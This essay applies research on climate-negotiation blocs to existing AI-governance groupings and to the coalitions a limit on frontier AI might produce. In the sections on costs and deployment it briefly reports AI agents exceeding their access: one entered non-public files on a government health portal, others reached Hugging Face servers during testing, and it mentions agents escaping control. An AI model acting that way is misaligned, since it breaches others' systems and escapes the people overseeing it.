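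Bad data may explain some of these failures. Schuster notes that researchers disagree on how to estimate abatement costs and that estimates for the Kyoto targets varied widely. If bad data puts a country in the wrong category, the country counts against the theory even if its government weighed costs and benefits as the theory assumes.

Other failures suggest that the theory leaves out some causes. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta summarise Kawashima's 1997 interview study of five industrialised countries. The Netherlands and Germany led on climate policy, Britain and Japan followed, and the United States lagged. American interviewees stressed the high cost of cutting carbon dioxide, while those from the other four countries worried about the damage from warming. That fits the theory well. But interviewees also said that political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for cuts regardless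 of the cost or the evidence of damage. Britain responded to pressure from within the EU, and Japan wanted an active international role.

### What countries asked for before Copenhagen

Bailer and Weiler (2014), in *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations*, studied specific demands instead of broad roles. They coded more than 1,600 pages of proposals that governments had submitted in the two years before the Copenhagen summit, recording positions on how far industrialised countries should cut their emissions by 2020 and how far those countries' payments for emission cuts elsewhere should be compulsory. As a check, they interviewed delegates from 56 countries. The answers matched the coding closely on emission cuts (a correlation of 0.92) and fairly well on payments (0.69).

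As one would expect, governments asked for larger emissions cuts when other countries had to make them. On average, non-Annex I countries wanted industrialised countries to cut their emissions by 42 per cent, while industrialised countries favoured 31 per cent.

The authors then looked for what brought a country closer to the median demand, which they treated as a sign of cooperation. They found that:

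- More exposed countries were closer to the median on payments, by about 23 per cent for each point on the exposure index. Exposure had no clear effect on emission cuts.
- Countries with larger economies were further from the median on both questions. On emission cuts, the expected distance rose from 2.4 percentage points for the smallest economy to 6.0 for the largest.
- The share of GDP that came from oil, gas and coal had no clear effect on either question.

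These results are weaker evidence about the theory than they seem. The theory predicts that exposed countries will demand deep cuts, but on this measure a country that asks for much more than the median is as uncooperative as one that asks for much less. The largest effect was that Annex I countries were more than three times as far from the median on emission cuts as other countries. This is close to automatic, because most countries are outside Annex I and the median therefore falls among them.

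### Which countries talk alike, and which support each other

In *Institutional Roots of International Alliances*, Genovese, McAlexander and Urpelainen compared 959 national speeches given at the COPs from 2010 to 2016. They used an algorithm that turns each country's combined speeches into a set of numbers, so that texts on similar themes get similar numbers. They then estimated whether two members of the same bloc gave more similar speeches than other pairs of countries did.

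The table gives the extra similarity in standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores of all pairs are spread. The adjusted figures account for the annexes and for differences in climate risk, income, UN voting, distance, language and military alliances.

| Both countries belong to | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Clearly above zero after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILAC | 1.42 | 1.08 | Yes |
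| BASIC | 0.68 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Least developed countries | 0.34 | 0.39 | Yes |
| Like-Minded Developing Countries | 0.35 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Umbrella Group | 0.61 | 0.39 | Only weakly |
| OPEC | 0.16 | 0.02 | No |
| AOSIS | 0.27 | −0.02 | No |

The paper concludes that blocs of economically similar countries speak more alike, but this depends partly on how it sorts the blocs. It counts the Like-Minded Developing Countries as economically similar because all the members are developing countries, although the group includes both India and Saudi Arabia. BASIC's figure comes from only six pairs of countries. Language may explain much of AILAC's figure, because all six founders speak Spanish. In another of the paper's models, two Spanish-language speakers had speeches 1.16 standard deviations more alike than other pairs, but the adjusted figures above account only for whether two countries used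 different languages.

The result for the small islands is surprising, because no other bloc has so much exposure in common. Tuvalu used the word "vulnerability" 12 times in its speeches, and Singapore never used it. Members can still make the same demands when their speeches differ, because the alliance's chair presents the common position and each member can spend its own few minutes on something else. The finding is therefore compatible with the unity on emission targets that Genovese and colleagues could not measure and that Betzold and colleagues found in written submissions.

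Differences in income and climate risk had no measurable effect of their own. Income is only a rough stand-in for abatement cost, so this does not refute the theory, but the whole model explains just 8 per cent of the variation in similarity. The paper also reports that developing countries with similar climate risks speak more alike. The evidence is thin, since the effect is only marginally significant and the table reporting it labels its rows and models inconsistently.

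After adjustment, the speeches of two Annex I countries were 0.35 standard deviations more alike than those of a pair from different lists under the convention, while the speeches of two non-Annex I countries were hardly more alike than those of a mixed pair. Castro and Kammerer found nearly the opposite when they looked at who supported whom in the negotiating sessions. They coded 62,097 occasions between 1995 and 2013 on which one country or coalition backed or opposed another. In November 1999, for example, the EU suggested that more countries should limit their emissions in future, and China and India replied that Annex I countries had the main responsibility. Castro and Kammerer counted this as opposition to the EU and as agreement between China and India.

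The statistical model accounted for each country's characteristics and its past dealings with others, including whether two countries had the same friends and opponents. Countries in the same group, Annex I or non-Annex I, were still more likely to support each other, and this tendency was stronger among the diverse non-Annex I countries than among the more uniform Annex I countries.

Both findings can be right. Kenya and Saudi Arabia have little reason to talk about the same problems, but until the Paris Agreement they shared a reason to defend an exemption.

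### Other explanations

**Legal categories.** In *Constructed peer groups and path dependence in international organizations* (2014), Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa proposed that when an organisation sorts countries into groups, it can add new conflicts to existing ones. Castro and Kammerer's results support this. They reasoned that if the exemption held the non-Annex I countries together, the group effect should be strongest in discussions of emission targets, and they found that material incentives of this kind explained the effect best.

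Argentina faced those incentives in 1998, when it wanted to adopt a voluntary emission target but the rules allowed one only if it joined Annex I. Joining might have affected its development aid, and would have put pressure on other developing countries to follow. The categories and costs are therefore less separate as explanations than they appear, since the categories influence behaviour mainly by changing the costs of a rule.

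**Colonial history and G77 solidarity.** The G77 had been working together for almost three decades before the climate convention, and many of its members had been colonies. If repeated meetings build a common identity, the group effect should grow over the years. Castro and Kammerer tested for this growth, and their results did not support it. But loyalty that was already strong in 1995 would look like a constant effect, so solidarity from earlier decades could still matter.

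Almost all non-Annex I countries, which were exempt from Kyoto targets, belong to the G77, so it is hard to tell whether solidarity or the exemption holds the bloc together. Mexico and South Korea were exempt but outside the G77, and they negotiated with Switzerland instead. This suggests that the exemption alone did not keep a country in the developing-country camp. But both were richer than most G77 members, so wealth may explain their choice just as well as a lack of solidarity does.

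**Regional ties.** Distance has one of the clearest effects in the study of speeches. Countries one standard deviation further apart gave speeches that were 0.23 standard deviations less alike, about ten times the estimate for a similar difference in climate risk. Van Coppenolle (2025), in *New paper: Peer groups and climate ambition*, reports that countries tend to make more ambitious Paris pledges when others in their region do, and that the same is true among democracies and geopolitical allies. But countries tend to be less ambitious when others with similar incomes are more ambitious, which is a problem for any theory that groups countries mainly by wealth. Neighbours have similar weather, crops and energy sources, so part of the regional effect may come from similar exposure and costs.

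A country can act on several of these ties at once by joining more than one coalition. *Fragmentation in the climate change negotiations*, a 2020 chapter by Klöck and Paula Castro, describes a growing number of coalitions and sorts them into regional groups, global groups specific to climate, and global groups with a wider purpose. If a country's economy determined its allegiance, the country would hardly need to belong to more than one coalition.

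**Domestic politics.** National average costs don't show which industries bear them. Genovese (2019) argues in *Sectors, Pollution, and Trade* that high emissions make an industry oppose climate agreements mainly when it also trades heavily, because foreign competitors may not face the same rules. Using governments' official reports from 2001 to 2011, she found that support for climate cooperation was low where high-emission industries were open to trade. Two countries with the same abatement cost could therefore take different positions if their high-emission industries differ in how much they trade.

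Lobbying also affects how countries bargain. *Strategy in the climate change negotiations* (Bailer, 2012) used interviews with 58 delegations at Copenhagen and found that democracies used fewer hard bargaining tactics than other states of similar economic weight, but that domestic interest groups could push them to use more. These pressures help explain why particular governments are stubborn, but they explain bloc membership less well, because members of the same bloc can have very different governments and industries.

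The small islands and the least developed countries have small delegations, so they have a strong reason to negotiate in groups and share the work. But the need to share work does not determine what they ask for, and it cannot explain BASIC, whose members could all negotiate alone.

The evidence suggests that costs and exposure explain a bloc's main demands better than they explain its membership. The relevant cost is usually what a country would bear under a particular rule, which depends heavily on legal categories. Region, history and the need for help then influence which of several possible partners a country chooses.

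### Do blocs reflect shared positions or create them?

When two members of a bloc make the same demand, they may have joined because they already agreed, or they may agree because the bloc met and chose a common position. Most of the evidence fits both accounts. Genovese and colleagues note that governments usually release their speeches after coalition meetings, so coordination could affect the text. They also accept that countries choose their coalitions mainly because of existing interests.

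Sometimes the two can't be separated in the data. Bailer and Weiler gave a country its group's position when it had made no submission of its own. Castro and Kammerer counted speaking on another country's behalf as cooperation. Both choices are sensible for measuring positions and support, but they mean that the results partly reflect coordination within the bloc.

It would help to compare countries before and after they join a bloc with similar countries that did not join. The speeches from 2010 to 2016 would allow this, because AILAC and the Like-Minded Developing Countries both formed in 2012. The paper instead combines each country's speeches from all seven years, because the texts changed so little over time. That stability is a clue, because if AILAC's members were already giving similar speeches in 2010, the group cannot have caused the similarity.

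Castro and Kammerer also separate the two accounts by comparing topics. A bloc that merely coordinates its members should make their positions more alike on every subject it discusses, while a shared exemption should matter most when the exemption is at stake. The annexes suit this kind of research better than voluntary blocs because governments drew up the lists in 1992, so a country's position in 2005 cannot be the reason it was listed. Its wealth in 1992 may still explain both its listing and its later position, so the most useful comparisons are between countries near the boundary, such as South Korea and the poorer members of Annex I.

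Even better evidence comes from countries that change blocs for reasons unrelated to climate policy, as Britain did when it joined the Umbrella Group after leaving the EU. If British positions have since moved towards those of Japan and Australia, coordination is a likely cause, although Britain also no longer has to follow the EU's common line.

The UN's list of least developed countries allows a similar comparison because it has numerical thresholds. Countries just above and just below a threshold should have similar costs and exposure, so a difference in their demands would suggest that being on the list has an effect. If Laos, now off the list, stops asking for money reserved for the least developed countries while Bangladesh, which is still on it, continues, membership probably matters. Even then, one departure would not be enough to tell whether Laos changed its demands because it lost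 its place in the bloc's meetings or because it lost its claim on the bloc's fund.

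## Groups of states that have already formed around AI

Governments have not yet negotiated a limit on frontier AI, so no country has had to take sides over one. They have formed groups around AI for other reasons. The table lists nine, including the European Union and the talks between the United States and China.

| Group | Began | Members | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | 25 signatories by August 2026, led by the United States | Access to chips, minerals and markets |
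| Australia–Canada–India technology partnership | November 2025 | Three | Access to minerals, clean energy and technology |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 founders, led by China | A voice in rule-making |
| BRICS statement on AI | July 2025 | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members | A voice in rule-making |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | Open to all UN members; 40 experts on the panel | A voice in rule-making, and shared evidence |
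| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Testing methods |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2024 | European and other states | Human rights |
| European Union | AI Act in force since August 2024 | 27 | Binding rules for products and models |
| US–China dialogue | September 2026 | Two | Risks and incidents |

Most of these groups have several aims, so sorting them takes some judgement. By this count, two mainly seek access to chips, minerals and markets, and three mainly seek a voice in rule-making. The other four deal with safety, rights or product rules. None was set up to limit frontier AI.

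### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure AI's supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists seven original signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as founders, but they signed later.

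The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names India, Germany, Sweden, Argentina, Qatar, the Philippines and Kazakhstan among the later signatories. Taiwan, which dominates chip manufacturing, takes part but has not signed. According to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, the declaration does not appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would.

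The members want to depend less on China, but they contribute different things and expect different things in return. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, said Norway's sovereign wealth fund and minerals made it important (Banjo, 2026, *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group*). Norway hoped its companies would get better access to advanced technology (Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries, 2026, *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*). The Umbrella Group worked similarly when Japan wanted to buy emission allowances and Russia wanted to sell them.

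Joining also has a diplomatic drawback. Asia Society reports that Southeast Asian governments see membership as a bet on aligning visibly with Washington, and only Singapore and the Philippines have signed. In a 2026 survey, 76.8 per cent of Philippine respondents said they would choose the United States over China if forced to pick. Indonesia has the nickel and silica sand that chipmakers need, but it has stayed out and made separate arrangements with American partners.

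On 15 November 2026, ten participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The EU and the Netherlands did not sign.

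The declaration commits its signatories to protecting sensitive technologies, meaning those that would give hostile actors a significant advantage if stolen or illicitly transferred, or that could pose significant risks if misused. It proposes five working groups, including one on security and one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks". The signatories agreed to keep the technology from outsiders but accepted no restriction on what they build themselves.

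Many of these governments have also taken a position on regulation. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Helberg said the idea is that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A government could sign it and still accept a narrow limit on the most dangerous systems, but would have to explain how the two positions are consistent.

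### The World AI Cooperation Organization and BRICS

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them.

Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026), an Arabic news report, adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian members. Those figures add up to 28, one short of the total. Brazil's membership would be politically important, but it needs better confirmation than a single news report.

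The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Under the agreement, it will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". This mandate is broad enough to cover safety rules, but the published aims include no cap on training or deployment. Most of the named founders have no frontier AI company, so membership gives them a say in rules that would mainly bind others. China gets a forum that the United States does not lead.

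China also says the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which helped China present the new body as consistent with that position.

The BRICS countries took a similar position before the organisation existed. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders issued a statement calling for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and for developing countries to have fairer access to the technology. They did not ask anyone to stop or slow the development of frontier systems.

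AI groups have overlapping memberships, as climate blocs do. India and the UAE belong to BRICS and signed both Pax Silica declarations. Kazakhstan, a member of the Umbrella Group, has joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led organisation. A country that wants American chips and Chinese investment has good reason to join both groups, at least until their requirements conflict.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

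In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments and others a place to discuss how to govern AI. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

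The panel's reports, like the IPCC's, should inform policy without prescribing it. The panel covers only civilian uses of AI, so it can't assess the military competition that makes some governments reluctant to accept limits.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation said that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Many American allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. More than 70 countries did not vote.

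The United States lost the vote in the Assembly, though at a COP it could have formally objected and probably stopped the decision. But the vote only set up an advisory panel, and the Assembly has no power to impose a limit on American companies. The result is also weak evidence of support for limits, because a government can want independent advice without wanting limits.

### Safety institutes and middle powers

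The network of AI safety institutes connects government bodies that test advanced models or study how to test them. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. China was not a member. In December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

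Its members mainly share the work of developing tests, which saves smaller countries money and makes results easier to compare, much as pooled expertise helped the small islands in the climate talks. Most of the institutes have no legal power to stop a company from releasing a model. If governments agreed on a limit based on what a model can do, they would need tests like these to apply it.

Middle powers, countries with some economic and diplomatic influence but much less than the United States or China, have done less to organise. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to act together in a speech at Davos in January 2026. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the dominant states and the largest cloud companies.

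Two months earlier, Canada had agreed a technology partnership with Australia and India that covers clean energy, critical minerals and the wider use of AI. Australia and India have also joined Pax Silica, so the partnership is hardly a rival to the American group. These countries have so far organised around independence and supply, and have not jointly demanded that the leading developers slow down.

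### The EU and the Council of Europe

The EU is the only group in the table with detailed binding rules for frontier models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to foreign companies that offer such models in the EU.

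The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers amount to a conditional limit on deploying individual models in one market. They don't cap the computing power a company may use or stop anyone from training a model elsewhere.

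The EU also needs the products it regulates. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June 2026. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) gives secure chip supplies and opportunities for European business as reasons for signing. A stricter European position on frontier AI could put some of those benefits at risk.

The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. The treaty requires its parties to consider whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they find incompatible with human rights. Each government decides that for itself, and the clause concerns uses, such as surveillance, more than how capable a system may become.

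### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China host most of the leading AI developers, so a limit that left out either would achieve much less. In May 2026, presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would work on a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which both governments can want without giving up anything themselves.

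China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents.

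Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November meeting as the first, but China's commerce ministry had already reported the September session. Bessent told reporters that future talks could cover both AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons.

The November exchange had not taken place by 21 November. Both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session, and officials prepared the second through the same trade channel. Using the trade channel might let the two sides exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs or chips, which would work like a side payment, but a trade dispute could also interrupt the safety talks.

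Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The new understanding extends one from 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. It restricts how armed forces use AI but does not limit how capable the systems can be.

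The two presidents disagreed about wider rules on AI. Xi asked for closer coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any form of "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. Xi's position is more open to international rules, but "human control" is vague enough to allow almost any level of AI capability.

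The United States limits China's access to computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced China could buy under licence. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. These controls may slow Chinese developers, but they are meant to preserve an American lead. A shared limit would require the United States to restrain its own companies as well.

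### Who has asked for a limit

No government appears to have formally proposed an international cap, conditional halt or moratorium on the most capable AI systems. Governments came closest in Seoul in May 2024, when 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds beyond which frontier AI would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. China did not join that statement. Such thresholds could have become the trigger for a conditional halt, but the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced only a general declaration, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

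Governments have been much more willing to discuss limits on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on them, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Many countries want a treaty that bans some of these weapons. Such a treaty might not restrict the training of frontier models, so support for it doesn't necessarily imply support for a limit on frontier AI.

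At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, made voluntary promises that governments have not made. Each company would choose risk thresholds for its own models and, in extreme cases, would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The most direct requests for limits on AI have come from individuals. An open letter in March 2023 called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. A few researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed it. In October 2025, another public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Scientists and former officials signed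 it, but the officials did so as individuals and not on behalf of their governments.

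## Which coalitions a limit on frontier AI might produce

In climate talks, countries grouped more by what a specific rule would cost them than by their general circumstances, so coalitions over AI would probably depend on what governments proposed to limit. There are no negotiations on such limits to draw on, so except where a named source supports them, the costs, roles and coalitions suggested below are inferences from what each country builds, hosts and buys.

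### Costs and exposure

Under a limit, a country could lose revenue and investment, the growth that better AI would have brought, and any military advantage it expected from AI. Most of the lost investment would be in the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites a Stanford estimate that private investment in AI was nearly $286 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. Five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

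Computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. The estimate is more than a year old and covers only the clusters the group could identify.

Different countries dominate different parts of chip production. Taiwan made about 90% of the most advanced processors in the early 2020s, according to industry estimates, though new American factories have probably lowered that share a little. South Korean firms make most of the high-speed memory that AI processors need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used with them.

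Exposure covers loss of control over AI systems, misuse by criminals or hostile states, job losses, and dependence on foreign systems. A limit would not reduce all four. A halt on training might prevent a dangerous new system, but other countries would still depend on the companies already ahead.

That dependence became obvious in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models because their safeguards could reportedly be bypassed. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

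The table applies the cost-and-exposure grid to a strict limit of any kind.

| | Cost of a strict limit | Main exposure | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very high: investment, growth, military lead | Loss of control, misuse, jobs | Intermediate or dragger |
| China | High: growth, the chance to catch up | Loss of control, misuse, foreign chips | Intermediate or dragger |
| Chip suppliers | High for a few large firms | Misuse, jobs, foreign AI models | Intermediate |
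| Gulf data-centre hosts | High compared with their plans | Foreign chips and models | Intermediate |
| Adopters without frontier laboratories | Low to medium | Misuse, jobs, foreign models | Pusher |
| Poor countries with little AI use | Low today, forgone growth later | Misuse, with weak defences | Pusher or intermediate |

The United States and China could each take one of two roles, depending on whether their governments believe the warnings about loss of control. AI incidents could convince them, as forest damage changed West Germany's policy on acid rain. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on a government health statistics portal. He signed an international call for control of frontier AI the same month.

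### A halt on large training runs

Governments could ban any training run above a certain number of computing operations. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a developer with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach it, and one with 100,000 chips about 29 days. A ban at that level would therefore directly affect only a handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese.

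The United States would lose the most, because so much of its investment depends on the expectation of better models. Chip suppliers and Gulf hosts would lose less, since the same chips also run finished models. Adopters and poor countries would lose almost nothing at first. But a permanent halt would deny poor countries better systems just as they began to use AI widely, much as a lasting emissions cap would deprive the least developed countries of future growth.

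The United States and China, the two main developers, could disagree about where to set the threshold. Suppose that the largest American training run so far used 10²⁷ operations and the largest Chinese run used 10²⁶. A threshold of 10²⁶ would stop further progress in both countries and preserve the American lead, if developers could keep their existing models. A threshold of 10²⁷ would let China catch up. Each side could claim that its preferred threshold was the safe one, much as governments in Copenhagen chose base years that made their targets look more ambitious.

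Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a qualified agency to block the training or deployment of models that cross these thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. These rules would cost less than an outright halt, and the cost would fall on the same few companies. But they would be harder to verify from abroad, because inspectors would have to test the models. Amodei runs one of the companies affected, and he opposes stopping development altogether because he fears authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first.

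### A cap on advanced chip production

A cap on chip production would be easier to monitor, because only a few factories make the most advanced chips. It would also put the chip suppliers at the centre of the dispute.

Some chip suppliers could gain from a cap on output. If the cap reduced output by 30 per cent and the shortage raised prices by 50 per cent, revenue would rise by 5 per cent (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). Oil exporters restrict output through OPEC for the same reason. Chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea might therefore accept a moderate cap, as long as the extra income went to them rather than to chip designers such as Nvidia or to governments that sold licences. ASML would lose whoever received that income, because it sells machines mainly to companies that are adding capacity. Japan's chemical suppliers would also lose, because their sales depend on how many chips are made.

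China would resist a cap that covered its own chip factories. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said China was buying few of the American chips it was allowed to import while it tried to build its own industry, and was probably many years behind, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A worldwide cap would keep China behind. A cap that exempted Chinese factories would gradually stop working as they improved, so the United States would have little reason to accept it.

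An American rule of November 2026 already shows how a one-sided restriction affects countries that buy chips. It requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from renting computing power abroad, but it also burdens data-centre owners in those five countries. Under a global cap, Gulf states would face a similar problem on a larger scale, because they would have expensive buildings and power plants but too few chips to make full use of them. Poorer buyers would be the first to be outbid for scarce chips.

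### Limits on deployment

Limits on deployment would spread the costs much more widely. Developers would lose sales, and hospitals, banks and software firms elsewhere would lose productivity. Countries that use AI but have no frontier laboratories might support a halt to training and still oppose a ban on systems their companies already used. Gulf states would lose customers for their data centres. Poor countries would lose little now, but might object to giving up cheap medical advice or teaching where doctors and teachers are scarce.

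Such limits are the most direct way to protect jobs and can make misuse harder, but they do much less about loss of control. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Biometric Update notes that all the recent incidents of this kind happened in testing, before any customer had the systems. A country that fears escaped agents more than unemployment should therefore want rules on training and testing as well.

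### A US–China pact, or a joint refusal

The United States and China could make almost any limit effective by working together, or useless by refusing it. The closest climate precedent is the Copenhagen Accord, a non-binding agreement that the United States and the BASIC countries helped write.

The new AI dialogue between the United States and China has so far concentrated on measures that require little of either side. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the planned channel could work only if both governments required companies to report serious incidents and agreed on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought September's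 limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

The strongest objection to a pact is that the leading country does not want to give up its lead and the follower does not want to make that lead permanent. To get around this, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that both countries could promise, before either knows who will win, that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. A government may value a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources more than a 20 per cent chance of having everything. If it values outcomes by the square root of its share, for example, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.2, so it would prefer any guaranteed share above 4 per cent to the gamble.

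The proposal also acknowledges the main difficulty, that the winner would no longer have any reason to share. Such a promise would have to remain enforceable after one side had won, and nobody has shown how to achieve that.

A joint refusal is easier to imagine because it requires no enforcement. But both governments fear cyberattacks and weapons in the hands of outsiders, so complete inaction would not suit them either. They might agree to restrict everyone else's access to powerful models without limiting their own laboratories. Middle powers could reasonably consider such a pact worse than no agreement.

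### Suppliers seeking compensation

Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could demand money, guaranteed orders or security promises before accepting a cap on chips. Russia similarly held out for a larger forest allowance when the Kyoto Protocol could not enter into force without Russian ratification. Each supplier can also make itself hard to replace, at least for several years.

No supplier seems to have made such a demand, and the four have not acted as a group. Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration, but the Netherlands did not. Of the four, only the Netherlands signed the international call for control of frontier AI when the call was launched.

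The strongest objection to this forecast is that the suppliers depend on the United States for military protection and for designs and parts. Washington could threaten to withdraw that support, which is worth more to them than any compensation. Taiwan is also not a member of the UN, so it could not have its own seat in negotiations there. The suppliers therefore seem more likely to bargain separately with Washington than to form a bloc.

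### Exposed countries pressing for strict rules

The most visible candidate is the group of 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Union, who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September 2026. Their countries include Norway, Finland, Australia, Canada, Germany, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Bahrain. The leaders want mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

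The last point could become the basis of a conditional limit, but DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale* notes that the text does not ask anyone to stop or slow research. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would like an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He is prepared to keep it outside the UN if that makes it easier to accept.

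The grid predicts the list fairly well, because none of the signatories hosts a leading frontier developer. This is a weak test, though, since most other governments don't host one either and did not sign. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates signed even though they had a good deal to lose under some limits. Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration two months later, so they evidently saw no conflict between stricter testing and joining an American-led technology group. No least developed country was among the first signatories, even though the call includes a request that rules not widen the gap in access to AI.

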